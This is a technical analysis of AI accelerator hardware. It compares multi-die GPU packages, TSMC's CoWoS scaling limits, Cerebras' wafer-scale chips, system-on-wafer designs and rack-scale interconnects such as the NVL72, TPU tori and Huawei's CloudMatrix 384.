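The two dies exchange data over Nvidia's NV-HBI link. Nvidia gives its bandwidth as 10 TB/s, more than five times the 1.8 TB/s that NVLink provides between packages. If the 10 TB/s counts both directions, as the NVLink figure does, each die can receive 5 TB/s from the other. Each die's memory can supply only 4 TB/s, so the link should not be the main limit when one die reads the other's memory.

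The interposer also makes HBM possible, because the B300's eight stacks connect to the compute dies over 8,192 data lines, far more than could practically run across an ordinary circuit board. Each stack has 12 layers of memory chips. Together the stacks hold 288 GB and supply 8 TB/s of bandwidth, half of it to each compute die.

The package appears to software as a single GPU. A program addresses the memory of both dies as one pool and starts work on all 160 processors at once. The hardware sends each request to the right die and keeps the caches coherent, so that a processor never uses an outdated copy of a value. Some older Nvidia products, such as the K80, also had two dies, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that those dies communicated through a relatively slow switch on the board and appeared to software as two GPUs.

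Blackwell's two dies do not perform exactly like one, because each reads its own memory faster than the other's. Programs run correctly without accounting for this, but the fastest ones keep data close to the die that uses it.

### Other ways to divide the silicon

Rubin's external connections are on two small, separate dies. According to Chu and colleagues, one holds the 36 NVLink connections and the other holds the link to the central processor. HWCooling suggests that the two compute dies are identical, so Nvidia would need only one design for both. It also suggests that the smaller dies use an older manufacturing process. Connection circuits benefit less than arithmetic units from a newer process, so this would reserve the expensive silicon for computing.

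AMD divides its silicon further. The MI300X's eight compute dies measure little more than 100 square millimetres each, for which the simple formula gives a yield of about 90%. They sit on four larger dies that contain cache, memory controllers and external links. Stacking makes the connections very short. According to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026), TSMC says its stacking method, SoIC, provides more than 50 times the connection density and five times the energy efficiency, presumably compared with dies placed side by side. Stacking also concentrates heat, which is a reason to put the compute dies on top, next to the cooler.

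Google's software presents Ironwood's two dies as separate devices, so programmers or compilers must divide the work between them, as they already do between chips. Huawei uses a second die to compensate for slower silicon. The two dies of an Ascend 910C together reach about 0.78 petaFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, less than the single die of an H100.

### What a second die adds

Adding an identical die doubles a package's peak speed, but it also roughly doubles the silicon, the power and, if each die keeps its own HBM, the memory. The B30A, a single-die version of the B300, would have about half its speed and memory. A shorter number format, by contrast, gets more operations out of much the same silicon and power.

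The next table compares each GPU's dense FP16 speed with its transistor count and maximum power. The two Blackwell rows and the Rubin row describe the rack versions.

| GPU | Compute dies | Transistors (billions) | Maximum power (watts) | Dense FP16 (petaFLOP/s) | TeraFLOP/s per billion transistors | TeraFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 | 700 | 0.99 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2 | 208 | 1,200 | 2.5 | 12.0 | 2.1 |
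| B300 | 2 | 208 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 12.0 | 1.8 |
| Rubin | 2 | 336 | 2,300 | 4.0 | 11.9 | 1.7 |

FP16 speed per transistor has not improved since the H100. Speed quadrupled in four years because the number of transistors quadrupled. About half of that increase came from the second die and half from fitting more transistors on each die. Power more than tripled over the same period. By contrast, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that GPU power consumption doubled only about every 15 years between the mid-2000s and 2025.

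In low-precision formats, speed has grown faster than transistor count. The B300 has as many transistors as the B200 but is 1.5 times as fast in dense FP4 and uses about 17% more power. Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as either and is 3.5 times as fast as the B200 in both FP4 and FP8.

Power does not have to rise quite as fast as the number of dies, because two dies can run at a lower clock rate and voltage than one and do the same work with less energy. This may explain some of the B200's advantage in performance per watt over the H100, since each B200 die draws about 600 watts instead of 700. Rubin gives up part of that advantage for speed. Chu and colleagues describe two default power settings for Rubin, 1,800 and 2,300 watts. The higher setting raises a rack's power draw by 20% but its performance by much less.

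Putting two dies in one package has advantages over packaging them separately. Data crosses a few millimetres of fine wiring instead of a circuit board and a switch, which takes less time and energy. The dies also share a larger memory. Just storing the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B takes at least 11 H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, but only three B300s, partly because the B300's memory stacks are denser. With fewer packages, less of the model's traffic has to use NVLink. A scale-up domain with a fixed number of packages can also contain more dies. Nvidia doubled NVLink's speed with Blackwell to keep the external bandwidth per die at 900 GB/s, the same as an H100's.

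### How large packages can grow

TSMC measures the size of a package in reticles, including the area under the HBM stacks. Its plans have become much more ambitious.

| Year | Largest CoWoS size (reticles) | Contents or status |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.5 | first generation |
| By 2024 | 3.3 | up to 8 HBM stacks |
| 2026 | 5.5 | in production; up to 12 HBM stacks |
| 2027 | 9 to 9.5 | earlier plan |
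| 2028 | 14 | planned; about 10 large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks |
| 2029 | more than 14 | planned; up to 24 HBM stacks |

The early sizes and the plan for 9 reticles come from DIGITIMES, and the sizes for 2026 and 2028 come from an April announcement by TSMC (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* gives the earlier maximum of 9.5 and the 24 stacks planned for 2029. TSMC also plans a 40-reticle product that occupies most of a wafer. TrendForce reports that Intel, which offers a competing method called EMIB-T, expects to exceed 12 reticles by 2028.

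Package size grew about 3.7-fold between 2016 and 2026, doubling roughly every five years. Going from 5.5 reticles to 14 by 2028 would require a doubling in about a year and a half. TrendForce reports that more than 98% of TSMC's current 5.5-reticle packages work (99% for some products), but this does not show that packages two and a half times as large will work as often.

Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's GPU for 2027, is a reason for caution. In March 2026, Nvidia presented it with four compute dies of 800 square millimetres each (heise online, *Kyber Rack*) and a terabyte of memory (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*). Two weeks later, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) cited Taiwanese reports that manufacturers were still planning for two dies. A post that AI Gossip (2026) republished put the four-die package at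 7.5 to 8 reticles, much larger than TSMC now produces. On 30 June, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* repeated a SemiAnalysis report that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version over "manufacturing execution concerns".

None of these reports is official. Nvidia said in July that "our roadmap is intact". However, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) notes that Huang did not address a rumoured delay to the Kyber rack, which is to hold Rubin Ultra. Two dies per package is the better assumption for now, so a rack of 144 packages would contain 288 compute dies instead of 576.

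The change would halve the speed of each package but would not reduce the supply of computing power much. Customers who want the same computing power would buy about as many dies in twice as many packages. The republished post mentions a plan to mount two dual-die packages side by side on one board, and reports that TSMC's wafer production would not fall.

Warping was one reported reason for the change. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra reportedly sticking to a dual-die design* mentions warping in the four-die version. Silicon expands less than the substrate when heated, so a package bends as its temperature changes, and bonds can crack or fail to form. At the same curvature, the height of the bend grows with the square of the package's width, and so in proportion to its area. A 14-reticle package would therefore bend about two and a half times as far as a 5.5-reticle one. Rubin has the same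 number of compute dies as Blackwell but already needs more support. Chu and colleagues describe an added stiffener and a two-part lid.

Packaging capacity limits how many large packages TSMC can make. In July 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Jun He, who runs TSMC's advanced packaging, said in August that the company was "getting very close" to meeting demand after nearly doubling capacity in each of the past three years. But *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages in September of both packaging and the advanced wafers from which TSMC cuts the dies. CoWoS output may reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*).

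Larger packages do not increase the total interposer area this capacity can supply. By area alone, a standard 300 mm wafer has room for at most 14 interposers of 5.5 reticles or five of 14 reticles, and large rectangles tend to waste more of a round wafer's edge. Rectangular panels would waste less, but Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* that TSMC does not expect them to replace CoWoS for the largest processors soon.

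Memory may be a tighter limit than packaging. He named memory and ABF, an insulating film used in package substrates, as the main bottlenecks in AI hardware supply. In August, *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026) reported that Nvidia was testing versions of Rubin Ultra with much less memory because of the HBM shortage. *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported that by September Nvidia was moving from 12 layers per stack to 8. If the two-die version has eight stacks, as SemiAnalysis expects, it will contain 64 layers of memory, compared with 96 in Rubin. Each layer would have to hold 50% more than Rubin's to match Rubin's total of 288 gigabytes.

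High memory bandwidth is also hard to achieve. Nvidia lists up to 22 TB/s for Rubin in a technical post and 19.2 TB/s in specifications elsewhere. Chu and colleagues expected the first shipments to be closer to 20 TB/s than 22 because suppliers were struggling to reach the required speed.

Power is the remaining limit. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* doubted that Rubin CPX, a planned single-die accelerator, could exceed 1 watt per square millimetre. Rubin draws 2,300 watts, or about 1.4 watts per square millimetre of compute die, although its memory and connection dies use some of that power. The limit on power density therefore evidently depends on the design and its cooling. Ten compute dies at Rubin's power per die would draw 11,500 watts in a package about 11 centimetres on each side. Spreading them over five packages would make the heat easier to remove, but most of the traffic between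 dies would then have to use NVLink.

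## Processors the size of a wafer

A package with ten large compute dies would be about 11 centimetres wide. Two existing methods make larger devices, nearly the size of a 300 mm wafer. The American company Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and wires together the areas printed by separate exposures. TSMC cuts up the wafer as usual, tests the dies, and mounts the good ones and their memory on a wafer-sized carrier. TSMC calls this system-on-wafer, and Tesla was an early user, with its Dojo training computer.

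### Wiring 84 exposures together

A lithography machine prints Cerebras' current chip, the Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3), as a 12-by-7 grid of 84 identical exposures, each within the reticle limit. Manufacturers normally leave narrow strips between exposures, called scribe lines, where a saw later separates the dies. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) explain in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* that Cerebras runs wires across these strips, so one network connects all the cores (small processors with their own memory). The chip is a square measuring 21.5 centimetres on each side, with an area of 46,225 square millimetres.

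A device this large always has defects. Cerebras expects 46 at a density of 0.1 per square centimetre, and by the simple yield formula, the chance of a perfect device is about one in 10²⁰. Cerebras therefore builds in spare cores, which WikiChip Fuse's *A Look at Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* compares to the spare parts that memory makers include. The WSE-3 has 970,000 cores, of which Cerebras enables 900,000, and the network routes data around the defective ones. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras also orders custom masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch. This adds to the cost, but nearly every wafer from TSMC is then usable.

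Small cores make a wafer-sized chip possible, but they do not make its silicon cheaper. Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* (2025) compares the WSE-3 with 72 dies the size of an H100, the number that fit on one wafer. The 72 dies would have 59 defects, each disabling a core of about 6.2 square millimetres, for a total loss of about 360 square millimetres. A WSE-3 core measures only 0.05 square millimetres, so its 46 defects disable little more than 2 square millimetres. The GPUs lose 164 times as much area, but that is only 0.6% of their silicon. In practice, Nvidia enables 92% of the H100's processors and Cerebras enables 93% of its cores. A large square also fits poorly on a round wafer, so the WSE-3 occupies about 65% of the wafer's area, compared with 83% for the 72 dies.

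### Power, heat and expansion

The WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts at roughly 1 volt, or about 25,000 amperes. Bringing that much current in from the edges would waste much power, so it enters through the face of the wafer. Behind each of the 84 exposures, a converter lowers the voltage just before the current reaches the silicon. In the newer CS-4 system, the conversion happens 0.5 mm from the wafer, according to Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, compared with about 50 mm on a conventional GPU board.

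Heat passes through the opposite face into a copper plate with fine water channels. The wafer produces an average of 0.54 watts per square millimetre, much less than Rubin's 1.4, but over a far larger area. Xie and colleagues explain that an air-cooled heat spreader this wide would dry out because its liquid could not flow back quickly enough. Cerebras' Oklahoma data centre supplies the systems with water at about 21°C. Nvidia's racks can use water at up to 45°C, so their operators can do without chillers for more of the year.

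The wafer and its circuit board also expand by different amounts when heated. Silicon grows by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree, and a typical circuit board by about 16 millionths. If both warm by 50 degrees, the board's edge moves about 0.07 mm further from the centre than the wafer's, roughly seven times the mismatch under an H100 die. Rigid joints could crack the wafer. Cerebras therefore uses a flexible connector between wafer and board, and presses the cooling plate against the silicon without fixing it there, so the plate and wafer can slide against each other.

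### Peak speed and bandwidth

About half of the wafer's area is SRAM, a fast memory that sits on the same silicon as the processors. Cerebras uses it in place of HBM. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) describes the latest version, the WSE-3 Turbo, as the same wafer at twice the clock rate. A CS-4 rack contains three of these wafers and draws 125 to 135 kilowatts.

| | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo | Nvidia B300 |
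|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 peak with skipped zeros (petaFLOP/s) | 125 | 250 | 5 |
| Dense FP16 peak (petaFLOP/s) | 15.6 | 31 | 2.5 |
| Main memory (GB) | 44 | 44 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 21,000 | 43,200 | 8 |
| Bandwidth to other devices, one way (TB/s) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 25 | about 43 | 1.4 |

Cerebras' advertised peaks of 125 and 250 petaFLOP/s per wafer, and 750 per CS-4 rack, all assume sparsity. Its CS-4 product page lists the 250 figure without mentioning sparsity, but ServeTheHome labels the rack figure as sparse FP16. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Cerebras has not disclosed a dense equivalent for the WSE-3. Xie and colleagues derive a dense figure of 15.6 petaFLOP/s from Cerebras' assumption that seven of every eight values are zero, and the Turbo figure in the table uses the same ratio.

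When skipped zeros count as operations, a CS-4 rack appears about twice as fast as a GB300 NVL72 in FP16, at 750 petaFLOP/s against 360, but in dense FP16 it is about half as fast, at 94 against 180. The WSE-3 also performs about a quarter as many dense operations per square millimetre as the H100, and a third as many per watt as the B300. TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* made a similar point about the previous generation and added that memory often limits large models more than arithmetic does.

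The wafer's main advantage is its memory bandwidth. When a model generates text for a single user, the chip uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition per token. With 8-bit weights, that is two operations for each byte the chip reads. A B300 reads 8 TB/s, so it can perform at most 16 trillion of these operations per second, 0.3% of its dense FP8 peak. GPUs avoid most of this waste by using each weight they read for many users at once, but each user then waits longer for a token. The WSE-3 can read more than one byte per operation, so its memory can keep all its arithmetic units busy even for one user.

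### Fitting a trillion parameters

SRAM takes up far more silicon per byte than HBM. At 8 bits per weight, a model with one trillion parameters needs 1,000 GB. With 44 GB of SRAM per wafer, keeping all the weights on the wafers requires at least 23 of them.

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights (GB) | Wafers | B300 packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 | 46 | 7 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 23 | 4 |
| 4.5 (NVFP4 with its scales) | 563 | 13 | 2 |

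These minimums leave little room for the key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model keeps for every earlier token in a conversation. The cache grows with the number of users and the length of their texts. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, Xie and colleagues estimate a minimum of about 20 wafers, which implies roughly 4 bits per weight. Serving 256 requests at once would take about 40 wafers and cost more than $20 million.

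Adding wafers is awkward because each one has little external bandwidth. All 84 exposures must be identical, so circuits for external links at the wafer's edge would also appear in the middle, where they would be useless. The low bandwidth rules out tensor parallelism between wafers. Cerebras instead uses pipeline parallelism, which sends only small intermediate results from one wafer to the next.

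Each token must therefore pass through all 23 wafers in turn. On the older CS-3, each transfer takes about 5 microseconds, for a total of about 115 microseconds. At 2,000 tokens per second, this uses almost a quarter of the 500 microseconds available per token. Direct links in the CS-4 cut each transfer to as little as 2 microseconds. Keeping every wafer busy requires at least 23 batches of requests in progress, and each batch needs space for its caches.

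Cerebras claims that the CS-4 can generate more than 1,000 tokens per second with models of over 50 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per weight, such a model would fill about 570 wafers. The transfers alone would take 1.1 milliseconds per token, which is too slow for 1,000 tokens per second. The claim could still hold if the model used fewer than 4 bits per weight, or if it produced several tokens per pass, as it can when a smaller model drafts them for it to check.

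Newer manufacturing processes will not increase SRAM capacity much. Cerebras' three generations of wafer have had 18, 40 and 44 GB of SRAM. Xie and colleagues report that SRAM cells in TSMC's most common 3-nanometre process are no smaller than in its 5-nanometre one.

### Measured speed and estimated cost

*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of commercial AI services, measured 2,988 tokens per second from a Cerebras service running gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. The test sent one request at a time, each with a prompt of 10,000 tokens. According to Xie and colleagues, such speeds far exceed those of any system in SemiAnalysis' own benchmark of GPUs and similar accelerators.

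Cerebras' claim that the CS-4 is up to 30 times as fast as GPUs is harder to assess. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* traces it to over 4,400 tokens per second per user, which implies about 150 for GPUs running the same model. Xie and colleagues consider 100 tokens per second realistic for Blackwell GPUs serving a reasonable number of users, and 200 the theoretical limit. They expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 on frontier models, a gain of 20 to 40 times. The gain in actual service has been smaller so far, with OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, which uses Cerebras hardware, running its GPT-5.6 Sol model about 14 times faster, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*.

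Cost comparisons are still based on estimates. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues estimated that the parts for one CS-3 and its supporting server cost $450,000, and calculated that 24 CS-3s cost about as much as five GB300 racks.

| | 24 CS-3 systems | Five GB300 NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory (TB) | 1.1 | 104 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 504,000 | 2,880 |
| Dense FP16 peak (petaFLOP/s) | 375 | 900 |

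For the same money, the wafers provide 175 times the memory bandwidth but about a hundredth of the memory. They suit customers who will pay extra for speed, while the racks can serve many more users with long texts. The CS-4 should narrow the gap in arithmetic, since Xie and colleagues expect each Turbo wafer to cost about as much as its predecessor. But they expect little improvement in performance per watt, because power nearly doubles too. Cerebras advertises up to ten times the throughput per watt, which is plausible only at certain speeds per user, such as those the CS-3 can barely reach.

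### TSMC's system-on-wafer and Tesla's Dojo

TSMC's method keeps HBM, mounting it and logic dies on a wafer with the company's existing packaging methods, according to TrendForce's *Fueled by AI Demand, TSMC Targets its System-on-Wafer Manufactured with CoWoS* (2024). The dies need not be identical, so a designer could place connection circuits only at the edges, where they are useful.

The planned version, SoW-X, measures 40 reticles and has room for 64 HBM stacks, according to *TSMC Technology Symposium 2026 Overview* (Nenni, 2026). With stacks like Rubin's, it would hold about 2,300 GB, enough for a trillion parameters at 16 bits. Its memory bandwidth would be about 176 TB/s, less than a hundredth of the WSE-3's, if every eight stacks provided 22 TB/s, Nvidia's highest figure for Rubin.

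An assembly of tested dies can still fail. The compute dies and memory of eight Rubin packages would total 80 parts. If each part attached as reliably as in the B300 example in the previous section, about 85% of the assemblies would work. Each failure would waste far more silicon and memory than a failed B300, unless the system could run without the faulty part.

Those eight packages draw up to 18.4 kilowatts, so power and cooling would be nearly as big a problem as they are for Cerebras. As in Cerebras's design, current has to enter through one face and heat has to leave through the other. HBM makes cooling harder because its cells lose their charge faster as they warm. Expansion is also a problem, because at the same curvature a 40-reticle assembly would bend about seven times as far as TSMC's current 5.5-reticle packages.

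TSMC (2025) scheduled volume production of SoW-X for 2027. A year later, TSMC gave 2029, which is after its planned 14-reticle packages.

Tesla used a simpler form without HBM. Its first Dojo system joined 25 dies with 11 GB of SRAM in total, according to ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026). The next version was in production when UCLA CHIPS's *Expect a Wave of Wafer-Scale Computers* described TSMC's plans. But Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called the second generation an evolutionary dead end and said it made no sense to split resources between two quite different chip designs (TechNews, 2026).

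Musk restarted the project in January 2026, this time for computing in space. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* reported that the third generation would replace the SRAM-based design with several dies with stacked HBM. Tesla has given no date for this version. Tesla's experience is stronger evidence against relying on SRAM for training than against wafer-sized assembly, because SoW-X will have HBM.

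### A general alternative or a specialist

Demand for Cerebras' systems has grown quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity for deployment by 2028, with an option on a further 1.25 gigawatts. If CS-4 racks used all 750 megawatts, they would contain about 17,000 wafers. The contract accounts for nearly all of Cerebras' $24.6 billion order backlog at the end of 2025. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and could acquire up to 12% of its shares, so its order is not purely a judgment of the hardware. Cerebras has since found other business, including a Microsoft deal reported in November (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*).

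Wafers are arguably a general alternative to racks. OpenAI's use of them for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that they can run large models, not just small ones. They can also train models, because a CS-3 can keep a model in external memory and load its weights as needed. Loading a trillion 16-bit weights at 150 GB/s takes 13 seconds. That is far too slow for generating single tokens, but a training batch of a million tokens would take one WSE-3 more than six minutes to process even at its peak speed. The stronger objection to training on wafers is that GPUs provide higher dense-arithmetic throughput for the same money and power.

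Prefill also depends mainly on arithmetic, and Cerebras' partners are assigning it to other chips. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a joint system in which GB300 racks process the prompt and CS-3s generate the answer. Customers have begun installing it, and the companies plan 2027 versions with Vera Rubin racks and newer Cerebras systems. Cerebras is working on similar combinations with AMD and Amazon. One drawback is that the buyer fixes the ratio of the two kinds of hardware at purchase, whereas GPUs can switch between prefill and decode as demand changes.

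For now, wafer-scale processors are best understood as specialised machines for fast decode, though Cerebras' plans could change this. According to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the CS-5, due in 2027, is meant to reach up to 10,000 tokens per second per user. The CS-6 will stack DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, on top of the wafer, apparently to free some of the SRAM's area for computing. That would address the shortages of both memory and computing power, but Xie and colleagues doubt that bonding a second wafer to a wafer-sized chip will be feasible soon.

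## How a rack of accelerators works as one machine

Cerebras keeps as much of a model as it can on one piece of silicon, because the links between its wafers are slow. Nvidia and most other manufacturers connect separate packages with fast links. The GB200 NVL72 extended Nvidia's scale-up domain from a server of eight GPUs to a rack of 72 packages. AMD, Amazon, Google and Huawei have comparable systems. The wiring differs between these systems and determines how many accelerators can join a domain and how quickly any two can exchange data.

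### Inside the GB200 NVL72

The rack holds 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. According to Nvidia, each compute tray has four Blackwell GPUs and two of the company's Grace central processors (CPUs), which makes 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in all. The switch trays contain NVSwitch chips, which pass data between GPUs. Cartridges of copper cable connect the compute trays to the switch trays.

Each GPU has 18 NVLink links, and each link carries 50 GB/s in each direction. With two switch chips per switch tray, there are also 18 switch chips, and every GPU has one link to each of them. Each switch chip has 72 ports, one for every GPU:

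72 GPUs × 18 links = 1,296 links

18 switch chips × 72 ports = 1,296 ports

Because every GPU has a link to every switch chip, data can travel between any two GPUs through a single switch chip. A GPU can spread a transfer over all 18 switch chips, so it can send its full 900 GB/s to one GPU or divide it among the other 71. Nvidia's total of 130 TB/s for the rack is 1,296 links times 100 GB/s per link, counting both directions.

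GPUs can be wired directly to each other without switches, but this suits only small groups. Seventy-two GPUs would need 71 links each, or 2,556 in total. If each GPU divided its 900 GB/s equally among its links, it could send less than 13 GB/s to each of the others. Xu and colleagues point out that many links in such a mesh go unused when a program sends data between only some of the pairs. AMD's MI300X server connects its eight GPUs in a mesh like this. Nvidia's DGX-1 server of 2016 did not have enough links even for eight GPUs, so some pairs communicated over PCIe, the slower connection that ordinary computers use for add-on cards.

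Each of the NVL72's 1,296 links carries 400 gigabits per second in each direction, over two pairs of copper wires each way, so the rack contains 5,184 pairs. Copper needs no lasers or converters, but at these speeds the signal fades within a metre or two. Nvidia therefore puts the switch trays in the middle of the rack, with compute trays above and below them.

A scale-up domain does not have to match a rack exactly. Nvidia also described a version with 36 GPUs in one rack and another with 72 GPUs across two racks. The Vera Rubin NVL72 again has 72 GPU packages in one rack, but each has 36 links instead of 18, which doubles its one-way bandwidth to 1.8 TB/s. With one link from each package to each switch chip, the rack needs 36 switch chips.

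### What programs can do over NVLink

Nvidia says on its product page that the NVL72's domain "acts as a single, massive GPU". In some ways it does, because code running on one GPU can directly read and write the memory of another. It can also perform atomic operations, which change a value in a single step that no other processor can interrupt. Xu and colleagues note that GPU code can start some of these operations without involving a CPU.

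Such small, frequent operations need links that rarely lose data and add little overhead. On NVLink and most similar links, the receiver signals how much buffer space is free, so the sender never transmits more than the receiver can hold. If a packet arrives damaged, the device at the other end of that link sends it again, which is faster than resending it from its original source. Many scale-up protocols also shorten the addressing information in each packet. Xu and colleagues calculate that RoCEv2, a common protocol for data-centre networks, uses 334 bytes to carry 256 bytes of data, an efficiency of 77%. EthLink, a scale-up protocol from ByteDance, could reach up to 96%. Nvidia has not published enough detail to make a similar calculation for NVLink.

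NVSwitch chips can also do some of the arithmetic. In tensor parallelism, GPUs repeatedly add up partial results. Without help from the switches, they can do this by passing the data around a ring. Each GPU sends a piece to its neighbour, adds the piece it receives to its own, and passes on the sum. A second trip around the ring distributes the finished sums. With *n* GPUs this takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, and each GPU sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of its data. For the 268-megabyte block that Llama 3.1 405B produces in prefill, eight GPUs would each send 470 megabytes in 14 steps.

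When the switches do the adding, each of the eight GPUs requests the sum of one eighth of the block. The switch chips fetch that part from all eight GPUs, add the values and return one result. The GPU sends this result out once, and the switches copy it to the other seven. In total, each GPU sends about 302 megabytes instead of 470, so the minimum time at 900 GB/s falls from 0.52 milliseconds to 0.34. The saving is nearly half with all 72 GPUs, and the switches also avoid the 142 consecutive steps that a ring would need.

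In other ways the rack is still 72 separate GPUs. A single Blackwell package can start work on both of its dies at once, but in the NVL72 each compute tray runs its own operating system, and software has to give every GPU its own work and decide where the data goes. The program must also synchronise the GPUs before any of them relies on a value that one GPU has written to another's memory, because the GPU that wrote it may continue before the new value is visible there.

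Memory access is also uneven. A Blackwell GPU reads its own HBM at 8 TB/s but can receive only 0.9 TB/s over NVLink. If a program scattered its data evenly over the rack, 71 of every 72 reads would go to another GPU, and each GPU could read at only about 0.91 TB/s, a ninth of its local speed. The "30 TB of unified memory" that Nvidia advertises is even less uniform, because only 13.4 TB of it is HBM. The other 17 TB belongs to the CPUs and has a total bandwidth of 14 TB/s, compared with 576 TB/s for the HBM. Fast programs therefore keep most of their reads local and use NVLink for results the GPUs must share.

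### Switched racks and tori

The next table compares the main designs. The bandwidths derive from the manufacturers' specifications and count one direction only.

| System | Accelerators in one domain | Connection | Bandwidth per accelerator (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | one tier of switches | 900 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | one tier of switches | 1,800 |
| AMD Helios | 72 | one tier of switches | 1,800 |
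| Amazon Trn2 UltraServer | 64 | torus | 640 |
| Amazon Trn3 UltraServer | up to 144 | switches | about 1,200 |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | torus | 600 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | two tiers of switches | about 390 |

Helios is the closest to Nvidia's design. AMD announced it in 2025 for release in 2026, with 72 GPUs in a double-width rack. Its total bandwidth of 260 TB/s equals that of the Vera Rubin NVL72, and its 31 TB of HBM is about one and a half times as much. Helios uses Ethernet switches to carry UALink, an open protocol that several companies developed together. According to Xu and colleagues, UALink allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one domain because it identifies each one with a 10-bit number. It does not allow links between switches, so a larger UALink domain needs switches with more ports.

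Google's TPUs connect to each other without packet switches. Each Ironwood chip links to six neighbours, two in each of three dimensions, and links at each edge wrap around to the opposite edge, forming a three-dimensional torus. Google builds the torus from cubes of 64 chips, one cube per rack, and joins the cubes with optical switches. Each chip needs six links however large the pod becomes, so the number of links grows in proportion to the number of chips. In a full mesh, doubling the number of chips roughly quadruples the number of links.

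The drawback is that data for a distant chip has to pass through many others. If a full pod has the shape 16 × 24 × 24, data travelling between the two chips farthest apart crosses at least 32 links, which it shares with other traffic. When every chip sends data equally to all the others, half the traffic has to cross the 768 links between the two halves of the pod. At 100 GB/s per link, each chip can then send only about 33 GB/s. The same calculation gives 200 GB/s for a 64-chip torus, and in an NVL72 each GPU can in principle send its full 900 GB/s.

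Expert parallelism produces traffic of this kind. Xu and colleagues estimate that a group of 64 accelerators running DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, needs 117 to 235 GB/s per accelerator. The bandwidth per accelerator within one Ironwood cube falls in this range, but that of a group covering the whole pod would not. Google's customers can avoid the problem by keeping each group of experts on nearby chips and using the rest of the pod for pipeline or data parallelism, which need less traffic between distant chips.

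Amazon has used both approaches. Its Trn2 UltraServer connects 64 Trainium2 chips in a torus, while the Trn3 UltraServer, released in December 2025, connects up to 144 Trainium3 chips through switches. The switched design suits mixture-of-experts models. Google's much larger torus still suits training runs in which most communication is between neighbouring chips.

### Many weaker chips in CloudMatrix 384

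Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is the clearest case of a manufacturer making up for weaker chips by connecting more of them in one scale-up domain. It fills 16 racks, 12 with accelerators and four with switches. Copper cables cannot span that distance at full speed, so all the scale-up links are optical. One tier of switches connects the accelerators and a second tier connects the first-tier switches, so data passes through up to three switches.

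The next table compares it with the GB200 NVL72. Both power figures are estimates that SemiAnalysis published in April 2025.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Dense 16-bit peak (petaFLOP/s) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| HBM (TB) | 13.4 | 49 | 3.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Power (kilowatts) | about 145 | about 560 | 3.9 |
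| Dense 16-bit teraFLOP/s per watt | 1.24 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Each Ascend 910C is only 31% as fast as a Blackwell package in 16-bit arithmetic, but Huawei's system has so many more packages that it is faster overall and has far more memory for large models. Including its share of the switches and other equipment, each Huawei package draws about 1.5 kilowatts, compared with 2 kilowatts per package in Nvidia's rack. But each Huawei package does so much less computing that the same 16-bit work takes 2.3 times as much energy at peak speed.

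This tradeoff is reasonable for a buyer with plenty of electricity and no access to Nvidia's best chips. It requires software that can divide the work among 384 accelerators, each with less than half of a Blackwell GPU's link bandwidth. The extra chips and optical parts also cost money and give the system more ways to fail.

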